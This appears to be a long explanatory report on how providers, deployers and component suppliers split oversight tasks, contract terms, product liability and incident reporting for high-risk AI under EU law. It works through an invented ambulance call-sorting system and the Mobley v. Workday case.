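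The two companies had discussed the conflict between their systems, so better communication would not by itself have prevented the crash. Uber also had to work out which protections its component disabled and who or what would replace them. A customer can do this by listing the main system's safety functions and testing each one with the new component connected. In the invented ambulance service, the developer's output filter looks for phrases that dispatchers use, such as "short of breath", but callers say things like "I can't get any air". With call transcripts, the filter would block far fewer wrong proposals, even though nobody had switched it off.

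### Who has a right to the supplier's help

To do this well, the invented service needs information from the transcription firm. Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of anything "used or integrated" in it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article does not give the service a right to the information it needs from the transcription firm.

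The service is a deployer, so it is not a party to any such agreement. It would gain the right only if its changes made it the provider, which would also give it all of a provider's duties. The Act therefore gives the customer the least help in the common case where it connects a component and remains a deployer. The service has to negotiate for everything it wants from the transcription firm. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but the Act describes them as terms between providers and suppliers, so a deployer would have to adapt them.

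It is less clear whether the sorter's developer must have an agreement with the transcription firm. Article 25(4) does not specify who must have integrated the component, so on a literal reading two companies that have never dealt with each other would need a contract. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a narrower rule, under which a supplier has duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. He cites a recital of the Act that refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider". The narrower rule is more practical, but the transcription firm would then have no duty under Article 25(4) to anyone in the example.

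Schnurr uses three scenarios to show how quickly a provider loses sight of its suppliers:

| Scenario | What the high-risk system relies on | Whom its provider may be unable to reach |
|---|---|---|
| A system built on a general-purpose product | A product such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model | The company that made the model |
| Cloud services, further training and outside data | A model that a cloud company hosts, which the provider may train further and connect to changing data | The model's maker and some of the data suppliers |
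| Agents that use outside tools | Several AI agents with their own models, which call on web services as they work | The web services, which may not know what they are part of |

Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. In the Copilot case, the provider would ask Microsoft, which would ask OpenAI. The provider then doesn't have to find every company upstream, but any company in the chain can delay or lose the answer, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what suppliers owe one another. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct or the circumstances show that they knew of such a use and accepted it.

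The paper belongs to a CERRE series that received support or input from some of the think tank's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Regulators are members too, and the conclusions are Schnurr's own. His main argument, that nobody can sign an agreement with an unknown party, is sound regardless of that backing. But large technology companies supply many of these components and would benefit from a rule that limits suppliers' duties to direct contracts, so regulators should also hear from the customers who would bear the burden.

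Article 25(4) does not apply to suppliers who make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the invented service used open-source transcription software, it might have nobody to ask for help. But it could run the software on its own machines, keep the version it had tested and update only when it was ready to test again. For a service with a capable technical team, that control may be more useful than a supplier's promise to answer questions.

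Schnurr thinks the information suppliers give providers about accuracy should include how performance varies between settings, what makes it deteriorate and how the supplier tested it. A customer can ask for this information even without a legal right to it. The service, for example, would want to know whether the firm tested its software on mobile calls from a moving car and on people who were crying. Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that it gives on request. Suppliers should report updates unprompted, because a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of.

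The customer may have little bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues note that a customer may depend on a large supplier for something essential, while the supplier depends little on any one customer, and that smaller customers usually get a standard contract. The customer has the most influence before it buys, when it can still choose a supplier that announces its updates.

### Services that connect only at run time, and agents

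Some components are part of a system only while it uses them. An AI agent that looks up road closures on a public website has added that website as a component, perhaps without anyone at the customer deciding to. Schnurr calls it an open question whether Article 25(4) covers such services. A written agreement with every website an agent might visit seems infeasible. The open-source exception rarely helps, because free-to-use websites are not normally under an open-source licence. The amended text of July 2026 contains no separate exception for these services.

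Suppose the invented service adds an agent that recommends which ambulance to send, and connects it to a traffic website, a vehicle-location service and a tool that messages crews. The agent decides which of the three to use and in what order. If it takes up to five steps, there are 363 possible sequences, not counting changes in the traffic data. The service can test the common sequences on stored calls, but it can't test every combination in advance as it did with the transcripts.

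Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that ordinary oversight falls short with such systems. The agent saves no work if a person approves every step, and some harm will already have occurred if the person reviews only overall patterns. They propose that, before the agent starts, people set out rules, values and conditions for handing over to a human. Afterwards, people would inspect the agent's records and revise the rules. In the ambulance service, the agent might consult the traffic website freely but need a dispatcher's confirmation before messaging a crew. It would hand over to the dispatcher if the website's information was more than ten minutes old.

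Baum and colleagues generally assume that the deployer writes these rules, while the provider has to supply an agent that can follow them and produce records that people can check. The deployer is answerable for harm that results if its carelessness left the rules inadequate, and the provider is answerable if the rules were reasonable but the agent did not follow them. Baum and colleagues hold that both can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

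This philosophical argument has not been tested in working control rooms. It covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. The paper leaves open what happens when several people share the supervision or an institution is in charge, and both are true of the ambulance service. It also treats as unsettled whether writing such rules could count as substantially modifying the system and so make the deployer its provider. Its firmest advice is to postpone high-risk uses of agents that can't yet be supervised in this way. On its reading, the evidence suggests that many existing agents fall into this group.

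The European Commission's draft rule against splitting a system to avoid the high-risk category also applies here. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, considers the rule particularly helpful for agents. But the system's classification does not determine who watches each tool. The customer attached the tools, so it should limit the agent to an approved list and store what each tool returns. It needs these records because the website will have changed by the time anyone investigates and, as Schnurr notes, companies using an outside service usually have no access to its logs.

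### How supply chains scatter accountability

Many of these difficulties arise because each organisation sees only its own part of the chain, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". A company may know little about organisations even one or two steps away, and the chain can change each time the system runs. Typically no single party controls the whole chain. When something goes wrong, the customer may be the first to notice the strange result but still be unable to tell which part produced it.

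People who build components may also see the consequences as someone else's concern. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not think they had the power or ability to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder explains that engineers may not know how others collected the data they use or what later users will do with their product. Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is, but they give the ambulance service good reason not to assume that the transcription firm has thought about emergency calls.

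Poor records make the problem worse. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. They attribute it partly to the lack of common standards and reliable record-keeping across organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations among 20 themes that explain why nobody can be held to account for AI. It treats each of its categories as making accountability impossible, which seems too strong for the gap between two companies, since a list of versions with a name beside each test would close much of it.

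EU data-protection law offers a precedent for dividing responsibility along a supply chain. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, the EU's Court of Justice has held that several organisations can be responsible for the same processing of personal data, but that none is normally responsible for stages it does not influence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests similar criteria for AI: each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. These criteria matter most for risks that arise only when components interact, because there may be no single supplier that created the risk.

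Suppose the transcription software drops the word "not" and the sorter then ranks a dying man too low. The error came from the transcription firm, which could have warned that its software drops short words on poor lines. The developer could have made the sorter ask for confirmation whenever a transcript mentions breathing. But only the service knew that the two products were connected, and only the service could test them together, so it was best able to prevent this harm. Even if both suppliers had refused to help, the service could have prevented it by not connecting the products.

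Researchers know less about how often such failures happen. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there is still relatively little evidence on which organisations supply one another, and most of the work described here is conceptual, legal or based on interviews. A customer therefore can't look up how risky a given combination is, and its own acceptance test may be the only measurement available.

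## Writing the division into a contract, and what a contract cannot shift

The parties should write their agreed division of tasks into a contract, because the people who made the agreement will eventually change jobs. A contract can oblige each organisation to do its tasks, or to pay the others if it doesn't, but it cannot cancel what an organisation owes to an injured patient or a regulator.

### A responsibility table for the call sorter

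A responsibility table lists, for each oversight task, who does it, who answers for it and who must be consulted or told. Whoever answers for a task must be able to show that somebody did it. The table below is for the fictional ambulance service after it has connected the speech-to-text software to the developer's sorter. The three organisations agree among themselves who answers for each task, but their agreement doesn't settle who is legally liable if something goes wrong.

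| Task | Developer | Ambulance service | Speech-to-text supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong priority during a call | Told about repeated errors | Does it and answers for it | Told about transcript errors |
| Check a sample of unflagged calls | Consulted on which calls to check | Does it and answers for it | Told about transcript errors |
| Return patient outcomes to the drift monitor | Consulted on how many it needs | Does it and answers for it | No part |
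| Watch the drift monitor | Does it in office hours | Does it at all hours and answers for it | Told about a fall in the detection rate |
| Decide whether to stop the sorter | Consulted if there is time | Does it and answers for it | Told |
| Train dispatchers to notice errors | Consulted; supplies examples | Does it and answers for it | Consulted on typical transcript errors |
| Test the two products together | Consulted; supplies test cases | Does it and answers for it | Consulted |
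| Announce updates in advance | Does it and answers for it, for the sorter | Does it and answers for it, for its telephone system | Does it and answers for it, for its software |
| Keep records of each call | Does it for the sorter | Does it for what passes between the products; answers for the whole record | Does it for the transcripts |
| Correct errors that arise between the products | Does it for the sorter | Answers for it; decides whether to keep using the combination | Does it for the transcripts |

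The service is solely responsible for nine of the ten tasks, partly because it chose to connect the two products. If the developer had built the transcription software into the sorter before the sale, it would be responsible for testing them together and for errors between them.

The developer's engineers work only office hours, so if the developer were responsible for the drift monitor, it would have to hire night staff and charge for them. The service might still want this arrangement, since the developer built the monitor. If the service pays for night cover, this cell should change.

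The service may also dislike its duty to return patient outcomes, because it gives busy ambulance crews another form to fill in. The monitor can't detect a fall until the outcomes arrive, so the cell should include a number and a deadline, such as 18 of every 20 outcomes within 24 hours.

A developer that fears being sued may want the right to switch off the sorter directly. The service should keep this decision because it knows its own staffing. For a dangerous fault, though, the contract could let the developer require the service to change to manual sorting within 30 minutes.

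Disputes over training are mostly about money. The service has to train its own staff, but only the developer has a collection of the sorter's mistakes, and the developer may want to charge for turning them into exercises.

Both suppliers can truthfully say they tested their own products, but neither has the service's recordings, so the service has to test the two products together. It can ask whichever supplier released an update to pay for the roughly four staff hours each test takes.

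The transcription supplier may refuse to announce updates because it changes the software for all its customers at once. Without notice, the service can't test an update before dispatchers depend on it. It would have to rely on its daily comparison of 20 recordings, which can reveal a change only after the supplier has made it.

When three organisations keep separate records, the service is still responsible for the whole record, so it needs all three to use the same number for each call and synchronise their clocks. It should also store its own copy of each transcript in case the supplier deletes its copy after a few days.

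The last row covers cases such as the dropped "not" before "breathing". The supplier could reply that six errors in 200 words is the rate it advertised, the developer could reply that the sorter ranked the transcript correctly, and both could be right. The table requires both to work on a correction. It also lets the service disconnect the software while they argue, so that dispatchers don't keep receiving wrong priorities.

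For each "consulted" entry in the table, the contract should name a person and set a deadline for their reply. Otherwise the service could be accountable for a test it can't run because nobody has sent the test cases.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives a reason to make such a table but does not prescribe one. The European standards body CEN adopted the standard unchanged in March 2026. An organisation that follows it must determine its own roles in relation to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. Its top management must assign responsibilities and authorities, though the main text requires this only within the organisation.

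Annex A, a list of controls, covers relations with other organisations. Under one control, the organisation should ensure that responsibilities in the life cycle of its AI systems are allocated between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. Under two others, it should check that suppliers' products fit its own approach to responsible AI, and consider what its customers expect and need. None of the three specifies which party should take which task.

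An organisation may also leave out controls it considers unnecessary, if it records its reasons in a statement of applicability. It sets the scope of its own management system, which may not include every product. If the developer of the invented sorter shows the ambulance service a certificate, the service should ask for the statement and the documented scope. The certificate alone does not prove that the developer has agreed anything with its customers.

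### Published clauses on oversight, logs, updates and incidents

Few customers write such a contract from scratch. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that they are not binding, and the Commission calls them a working document. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association, offers *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* for two commercial parties under English law. These reflect the Act as of 11 October 2024, so they need checking against the July 2026 amendment.

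| Subject | EU model clauses | SCL's clauses | What the invented service would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The supplier builds in ways to understand, override and stop the system | The developer promises to meet Article 14 and the customer Article 26 | Which calls to check, how many and how soon |
| Logs | The supplier keeps the logs it controls for the whole contract, then hands them over; live access is optional | The developer promises that the system records events; a note suggests adding access | Records that match across all three organisations |
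| Updates | The supplier revises the documents at least after every substantial modification | Neither party may change the system's legal status without written agreement | Notice of ordinary updates and time to test them |
| Incidents | The supplier corrects faults immediately, tells the customer and cooperates with audits | Each party reports a likely link to the system, and both help to investigate | Contacts who answer at night, and deadlines |

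Both sets leave the practical details of oversight to the parties. The EU clause mentions two types of oversight measure, as Article 14 does, but describes only those that the supplier builds in. Any further detail belongs in Annex F, which is blank. For the invented sorter, the parties could use it to list the override button, the monthly test alarm and the daily check of unflagged calls.

The annex on accuracy is blank too. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article that refers to it "an empty shell". He expects most public buyers to lack the expertise to fill in the annexes and to accept whatever suppliers are comfortable with. The few with the expertise, he argues, would hardly need the model clauses. His criticism seems right about accuracy and oversight, but the clauses on audits and logs are more complete. The public body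 may audit the supplier, interview its staff and visit its premises once a year or after any substantial modification. It may also require the supplier to test the system in the public body's own environment, which the ambulance service would want before it trusted figures from another city.

One EU clause requires the public body to give the supplier information for managing risks, unless that information is confidential. This would cause trouble for the drift monitor. Patient outcomes are usually confidential, so the service and the developer would need a separate clause about them.

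SCL's clauses suit the third supply arrangement better because they require both parties to have written agreements with their own suppliers. SCL deliberately goes beyond Article 25(4), which gives only providers a right to their suppliers' help. An ambulance service that agreed to this clause would have to obtain the transcription firm's promise to help, so it should get that promise before signing.

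SCL also lets the developer suspend access to the system immediately after giving written notice if the customer seriously breaches certain terms. This would be dangerous in a control room, because an ambulance service could lose its sorter in the middle of a night shift. The service should insist on enough notice to bring in extra dispatchers.

The EU's AI Office has probably not yet published its voluntary model terms for providers and their suppliers. In the AI Act Service Desk's text of July 2026, the office still only "may" develop them, and Schnurr discussed them in June 2026 as a future possibility. He wants any such terms to be flexible enough for different supply chains, since a rigid template could soon become outdated.

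### Models borrowed from cloud computing

Companies that rent cloud computing are used to a simpler division, called the shared-responsibility model. The provider typically secures its buildings and machines, while the customer controls its own data and decides who can log in. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, has published a version for AI in which the model's developer is like a car manufacturer, the platform that offers the model is like a dealership, and the customer is like the driver.

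The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes a more detailed approach. Its AI Controls Matrix, published in 2025, lists security controls and indicates which kinds of organisation in the supply chain own each one. Such lists are useful for tasks that belong to one layer of the technology. The server that runs the sorter needs security updates, for example, and only the organisation that controls the server can install them.

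Many AI failures involve more than one layer. In the invented test of 200 emergencies, the sorter missed 10 when it worked from the transcripts, though it had found them when it worked from the notes. The transcripts of those 10 calls may contain no more errors than the supplier advertised, and the sorter may have treated them as its developer intended. If so, every organisation could have carried out all the controls for its own layer, and the patients would still have waited too long.

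ISACA makes the customer responsible for verifying the output, which works for someone who checks a report before publishing it. A dispatcher on an emergency call has much less time and may not be able to tell which layer produced a strange priority. The parties can still use a cloud-style list for security, but they need separate rows, like the last four in the table above, for work that involves more than one product.

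### What the parties can settle between themselves

The parties to a contract can decide who does each task, how much notice an update needs, who pays for tests and who reimburses whom after a claim. They can also cap their liability to each other, within the limits of national law.

SCL's drafting notes repeatedly warn that an agreement about who the provider is, or whether a system is high-risk, will not stop a regulator from reaching a different conclusion. The developer could still sue for breach of contract if the ambulance service promised not to retrain the sorter and then retrained it, although it might not be able to recover a regulatory fine that way.

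Patients are not parties to the contract. Suppose a court orders the developer in our invented example to pay a family €500,000, and the contract makes the service bear a third because it skipped an agreed check. The developer still owes the family the full €500,000. It can then claim about €167,000 from the service, or only €100,000 if the contract caps the claim at that amount. The cap changes how the two organisations share the cost, but the family should receive the same amount.

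### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for injured people to sue software makers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for death or injury caused by a defect even if it was not careless.

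A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a missed emergency does not by itself prove a defect. The developer of the call sorter could argue that nobody can expect perfection from a system with a published detection rate of 95%, but a court might reply that the patient never saw that figure.

The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer controlled its integration or connection. Authorising or consenting to the connection can count as control. If the sorter's developer approved the transcription software in an email, a patient might be able to claim the full amount from either company. If the service connected the software without asking, the developer has a better defence, although the transcription firm could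 still be liable for its software as a separate product. Developers therefore have a reason to be cautious when a customer asks whether a combination will work, and the customer may get a vague answer to an important safety question.

Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law defines substantial modification, the Directive uses that definition. An ambulance service that retrained the sorter could therefore take on a manufacturer's liability as well as a provider's duties, though this is less clear if it used the retrained sorter only in its own control rooms.

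The Directive also helps claimants with evidence. Somebody who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

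A further presumption applies to cases that are too complex for the claimant to prove. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes it as requiring the court to presume that the AI caused the harm. But the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant can rebut the presumption. Rebutting it will be much easier for a developer that has kept good logs than for one that has deleted them.

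The rule on third parties matters most for human oversight. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together caused the harm, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The developer could not reduce a patient's compensation by arguing that the dispatcher should have noticed the error. It also could not exclude or limit its liability to the patient by contract. Both rules make it harder to use the dispatcher as a moral crumple zone. However, the Directive does not normally cover an organisation that only uses a product, so claims against the ambulance service would depend on national law.

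### When poor oversight counts as negligence

Claims against a customer often depend on whether it took reasonable care. According to Htin, courts often use the Learned Hand formula, which is named after an American judge. An organisation is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Htin argues that the formula breaks down for some AI systems because nobody can say what a reasonable check would involve. If a hospital buys a tool that finds tumours no doctor can see, no amount of effort would let the doctor verify the result.

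The invented call sorter is an easier case, since a person can read the notes. Before the service introduced transcripts, checking the 34 shortest unflagged notes took 2.3 hours a day and found one missed emergency every two days. At €40 an hour, B, the cost of the check, is about €92 a day. Suppose a reviewer reads the notes within minutes and doing so saves 1 in 100 of the patients found. P, the daily chance of preventing a death, is then 0.005. If L, the loss from a death, is €2 million, P × L is €10,000 a day. That is over a hundred times the cost of the check, so a service that knew about the check and skipped it would be hard to defend.

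By the same arithmetic, the service should check all 343 unflagged calls, which would cost about €915 a day and could prevent deaths valued at €20,000. But this assumes that a reviewer who reads hundreds of harmless calls still notices the dangerous one. The formula is reliable only if the estimate of what people can do is accurate, and courts in other countries may not use it.

Htin proposes clearer duties for deployers and developers. Deployers would have to design oversight around human limits and train staff for the system's failures as well as its normal use. He points to the Sriwijaya Air crash of 2021, in which the pilots failed to monitor their instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. If a harm could not be explained, developers would be presumed negligent unless they could show they had followed a recognised standard. Both would have to monitor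 the system and report failures.

The duties for deployers fit the ambulance service well, but the developers' defence may be too generous. A developer could follow a general risk-management standard and still recommend a review that covers only flagged calls. Htin treats compliance as initial evidence of reasonable care, so a claimant would need the right to show that the recommended review could never have worked.

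### Mobley v. Workday

A US case is testing how far a vendor is liable for decisions its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's system. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination.

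Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reported that a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case against Workday to continue in July 2024. Workday had argued that it was only a neutral software provider. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

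The judge's questions before an earlier hearing suggest why. In one, quoted in EBG Law's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the judge asked whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The applicants might have no remedy if the vendor could avoid the law because it was not the employer, and the employer could plead ignorance of how the tool worked.

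The court has since conditionally certified a collective action over age discrimination, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court also approved a notice to potential members, possibly millions of people, and ordered Workday to produce its customer list. In June 2026 the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, according to FMG Law. Duane Morris notes that this was a decision on Workday's motion to dismiss, not a final ruling on the merits, and the court has not found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

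The employers may also be liable. KMK Law's *Outsourcing Hiring Won't Outsource Risk* notes that the court was not asked to decide their liability, and SGR Law expects disputes about which company must reimburse the other. These are questions of American discrimination law, so they would not decide a claim against the developer of an emergency-call sorter in Europe. But SGR Law adds that the court emphasised allegations of fully automated decisions without meaningful human oversight. A vendor therefore has its own reason to want the customer's staff to really review the output, because the more they merely accept it, the more the vendor appears to be making the decision.

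A vendor can also face claims outside discrimination law. After a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a US judge found that its IT contractor, Accenture, had its own duty of care to Marriott's customers, according to the privacy association IAPP. Accenture's long and close involvement in running the security systems was a significant factor. A developer that monitors a customer's system every day might face a similar argument, so it has reason to define in the contract exactly what it monitors and when.

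### Who should bear the risk

Customers usually argue that the vendor should pay for errors because it designed the product and is best able to test it. Vendors reply that an AI system's output is never certain and depends on what the customer puts in, and that their fees are too small to cover unlimited claims. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, sets out both positions. It concerns reports, software and other work that a vendor produces with AI, but much of the argument applies to supplied systems too.

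The vendor's point about fees is serious. Suppose the invented developer charges €60,000 a year for the smaller control room, where the sorter misses about 365 emergencies each year. If 1 in 100 of these led to a claim of €500,000, the total would be about €1.8 million a year, or 30 times the fee. A developer that had to pay all of it would raise its price or stop selling to ambulance services. The ambulance service can reply just as reasonably that it can't afford €1.8 million either and had no part in designing the sorter.

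Morgan Lewis recommends that each party bear the risks it controls. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the agreed specification and testing its work, and the customer for its own data, its modifications and any use outside the agreed purpose. Ordinary defects would fall under a general cap on liability, with higher caps for certain risks. For the sorter, the developer could promise to detect 95% of life-threatening calls from typed notes and pay if the rate fell below that. The service, which knew the promised rate when it bought the product, would bear the cost of misses within it. This division would not affect any patient's claim.

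Under one of the exclusions that Morgan Lewis proposes, the vendor would not have to pay if the customer failed to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review. This exclusion should apply only if the safeguard was feasible and would have prevented the loss. Otherwise, if the manual told the service to check all 343 unflagged calls, the service would probably miss some every day, and the developer could cite this after almost any death. SCL has an optional clause with a similar effect, under which including a step in the instructions does not prove that the step was reasonable.

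Control is also a poor guide when one party had no real choice. SCL notes, for example, that larger suppliers may revise their usage policies without the customer's involvement. The customer then bears risks because it has little bargaining power, even if the supplier could reduce them more cheaply. A small ambulance service may get better terms if it buys jointly with neighbouring services. It can also ask for things that cost the supplier little, such as notice of updates, detailed test results and a phone line staffed at night. If the transcription firm refuses even those, the service should add the cost of the extra risk to the price of the software before deciding whether to go without it.

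## Deciding who investigates a malfunction and who reports it

When a supplied AI system malfunctions, the customer usually notices first, often because someone has been harmed. Some of the investigating and reporting has to start before anyone knows which organisation's part failed.

In the invented ambulance service, which now feeds transcripts to the sorter, a woman calls on a poor mobile line and says that her husband is not breathing properly. The speech-to-text software drops the word "not", so the sorter proposes the lowest priority. The dispatcher also misses the word and accepts the proposal. The ambulance arrives after 50 minutes, and the man dies. At eight that evening, a supervisor compares the crew's report with the original priority and sees that something went wrong.

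### Five jobs after a malfunction

People use "investigation" for five jobs: containing the harm, preserving the evidence, reporting the incident, finding the root cause and correcting it. These jobs require different knowledge and access, so one organisation can rarely do all five well.

The service is responsible for containing the harm, because neither supplier can send an ambulance. It can do this before anyone has explained the malfunction. The supervisor has to switch the room to manual sorting, or at least disconnect the transcripts, and then look for other patients in danger. If 12 callers with the lowest priority are still waiting, calling them back is faster than listening to 12 recordings of 6 minutes each.

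The quickest ways to make a system safe often destroy evidence of what went wrong. A restart may clear temporary records, and an update replaces the version that failed. The transcription firm's next monthly update could be due tomorrow. Before anyone repairs anything, the service should copy the recording, the transcript, the sorter's proposal and whatever the dispatcher saw on the screen, and each supplier should keep the version it was running. That same evening, the dispatcher should also write down what he heard, before other people's theories affect his memory.

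Reporting requires only a reasonable suspicion. If the service waited until it knew the cause, other customers of the transcription firm would keep using the same software without a warning.

Finding the root cause usually takes longest, because somebody has to look inside each product and at what passed between them. The organisation that made the error may not be the one best able to correct it. For example, if the transcription firm can't stop its software from dropping short words on poor lines, the developer could make the sorter ask for confirmation, or the service could go back to typed notes for those calls.

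| Job | The developer supplies only the main system | The developer adds supporting tools | The customer adds third-party components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | The customer stops the system and looks for others at risk | The customer; the developer calls at once if its monitor shows the fault first | The customer stops the system or disconnects the component |
| Preserve the evidence | The customer saves inputs, outputs and outcomes; the developer keeps the version that failed | The developer also saves the tools' data; the customer takes its own copy | The customer saves what passed between the parts; each supplier keeps its version and logs |
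| Report | The customer tells the developer and the authority; the developer files the full report | The same | The same, unless connecting the component made the customer the provider |
| Find the root cause | The developer leads; the customer examines its own procedures | The developer leads; somebody else checks the tools | The customer leads; each supplier examines its own part |
| Correct it | The developer corrects the system; the customer corrects its procedures | The developer also corrects the tools; the customer corrects settings and staffing | Each supplier corrects its own part; the customer decides whether to reconnect them |

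The table's entries on reporting follow the AI Act, while the others are recommendations. A customer with no technical staff could hire somebody to lead the investigation on its behalf, but it should still decide what the investigation must explain.

### Who should lead the search for the cause

There are at least four reasonable ways to choose the lead investigator, and after the death in the invented example they favour different organisations.

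| Who should lead | Whom this favours in the invented case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controlled the part that failed | The transcription firm, if the fault is the missing word; the developer, if the fault is a sorter that relied on a single word | Somebody has to find the failed part first |
| Whoever holds the evidence | Nobody clearly: the service has the recording, the developer the sorter's log and the firm its own log | The holder can decide what the others see |
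| Whoever assembled the whole | The ambulance service | It may lack the skills, and its own testing may be at fault |
| Whoever has least reason to favour one answer | An outsider | An outsider is slower, costs more and needs help from everyone else |

Control is the most natural criterion when there is only one product. If the developer supplied the sorter alone and dispatchers still typed their notes, the developer would control the part most likely to have failed, hold much of the evidence and have assembled the system. The only objection would be its self-interest, and the service could limit that problem by keeping its own records.

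Once the customer adds a component, it becomes circular to assign the investigation to whoever controls the faulty part. The developer can show that the sorter ranked the transcript correctly, and the transcription firm can show that its software made no more errors than advertised. Both will then have investigated the parts they control without explaining the death.

The service should lead the investigation in this case because neither supplier's examination covers the combination, which includes the decision to let one word determine a priority. It also has a contract with each supplier, so it can ask both for help even if they have never dealt with each other. But the service has its own interest in what the investigation finds. If it accepted the software after the test on 200 calls, which was too small to show that transcripts were safe, its investigators might find fault with the firm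 quickly but take longer to ask who approved the test.

After a death, the service should appoint an outsider to decide on the conclusions, even if its own staff collect the evidence. An outsider would usually be excessive for an error that the dispatcher caught. The parties could agree in advance on whom to appoint, since they are unlikely to agree soon after a death.

A developer that says its own part works should have to give the customer the exact input it tested, the version number and the output, so that the customer can repeat the test. It should also explain what it means by "works", because a sorter can follow its design even if its designers never considered that a transcript might be missing a word.

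### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires both parties to report serious incidents but gives the investigation to the provider, normally the developer. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then notify the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce product rules) and whoever imported or distributed the system. An authority should therefore receive reports from both parties and can compare them.

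The European Commission's *Article 73*, a copy of the law as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. The provider has to report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on what happened:

| Serious incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
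| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the ambulance service noticed the death on a Monday, the developer's report would be due by Thursday of the following week. The Act counts the ten days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" became aware. This probably refers to cases in which the deployer does the reporting itself, but it could also mean that the developer's time starts when the service finds out. If so, a service that waited six days to telephone would leave the developer only four. Under either reading, the service should call the developer the same evening.

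The provider does not need to have found the root cause by then, because it may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, offers separate options for initial, follow-up and final reports. It has fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date the manufacturer knew it had to report. In the invented case, a long gap between the first two dates would suggest slow feedback from the ambulance crews, and one between the second and third would suggest slow communication or hesitation at the developer.

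After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The sorter's developer could still alter it once the authorities know, and the service could switch to manual sorting at any time because that doesn't change the sorter.

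The rule protects less evidence than it seems to. It binds only the provider, so it does not stop the transcription firm from installing its monthly update the next morning. It also mentions only investigations, and a developer might argue that an emergency repair is not one. It is safer to copy everything first and to tell the authority about the repair as well.

Some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also made the general-purpose model inside them. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The hypothetical developer doesn't make general-purpose models, so it would report to the national authority.

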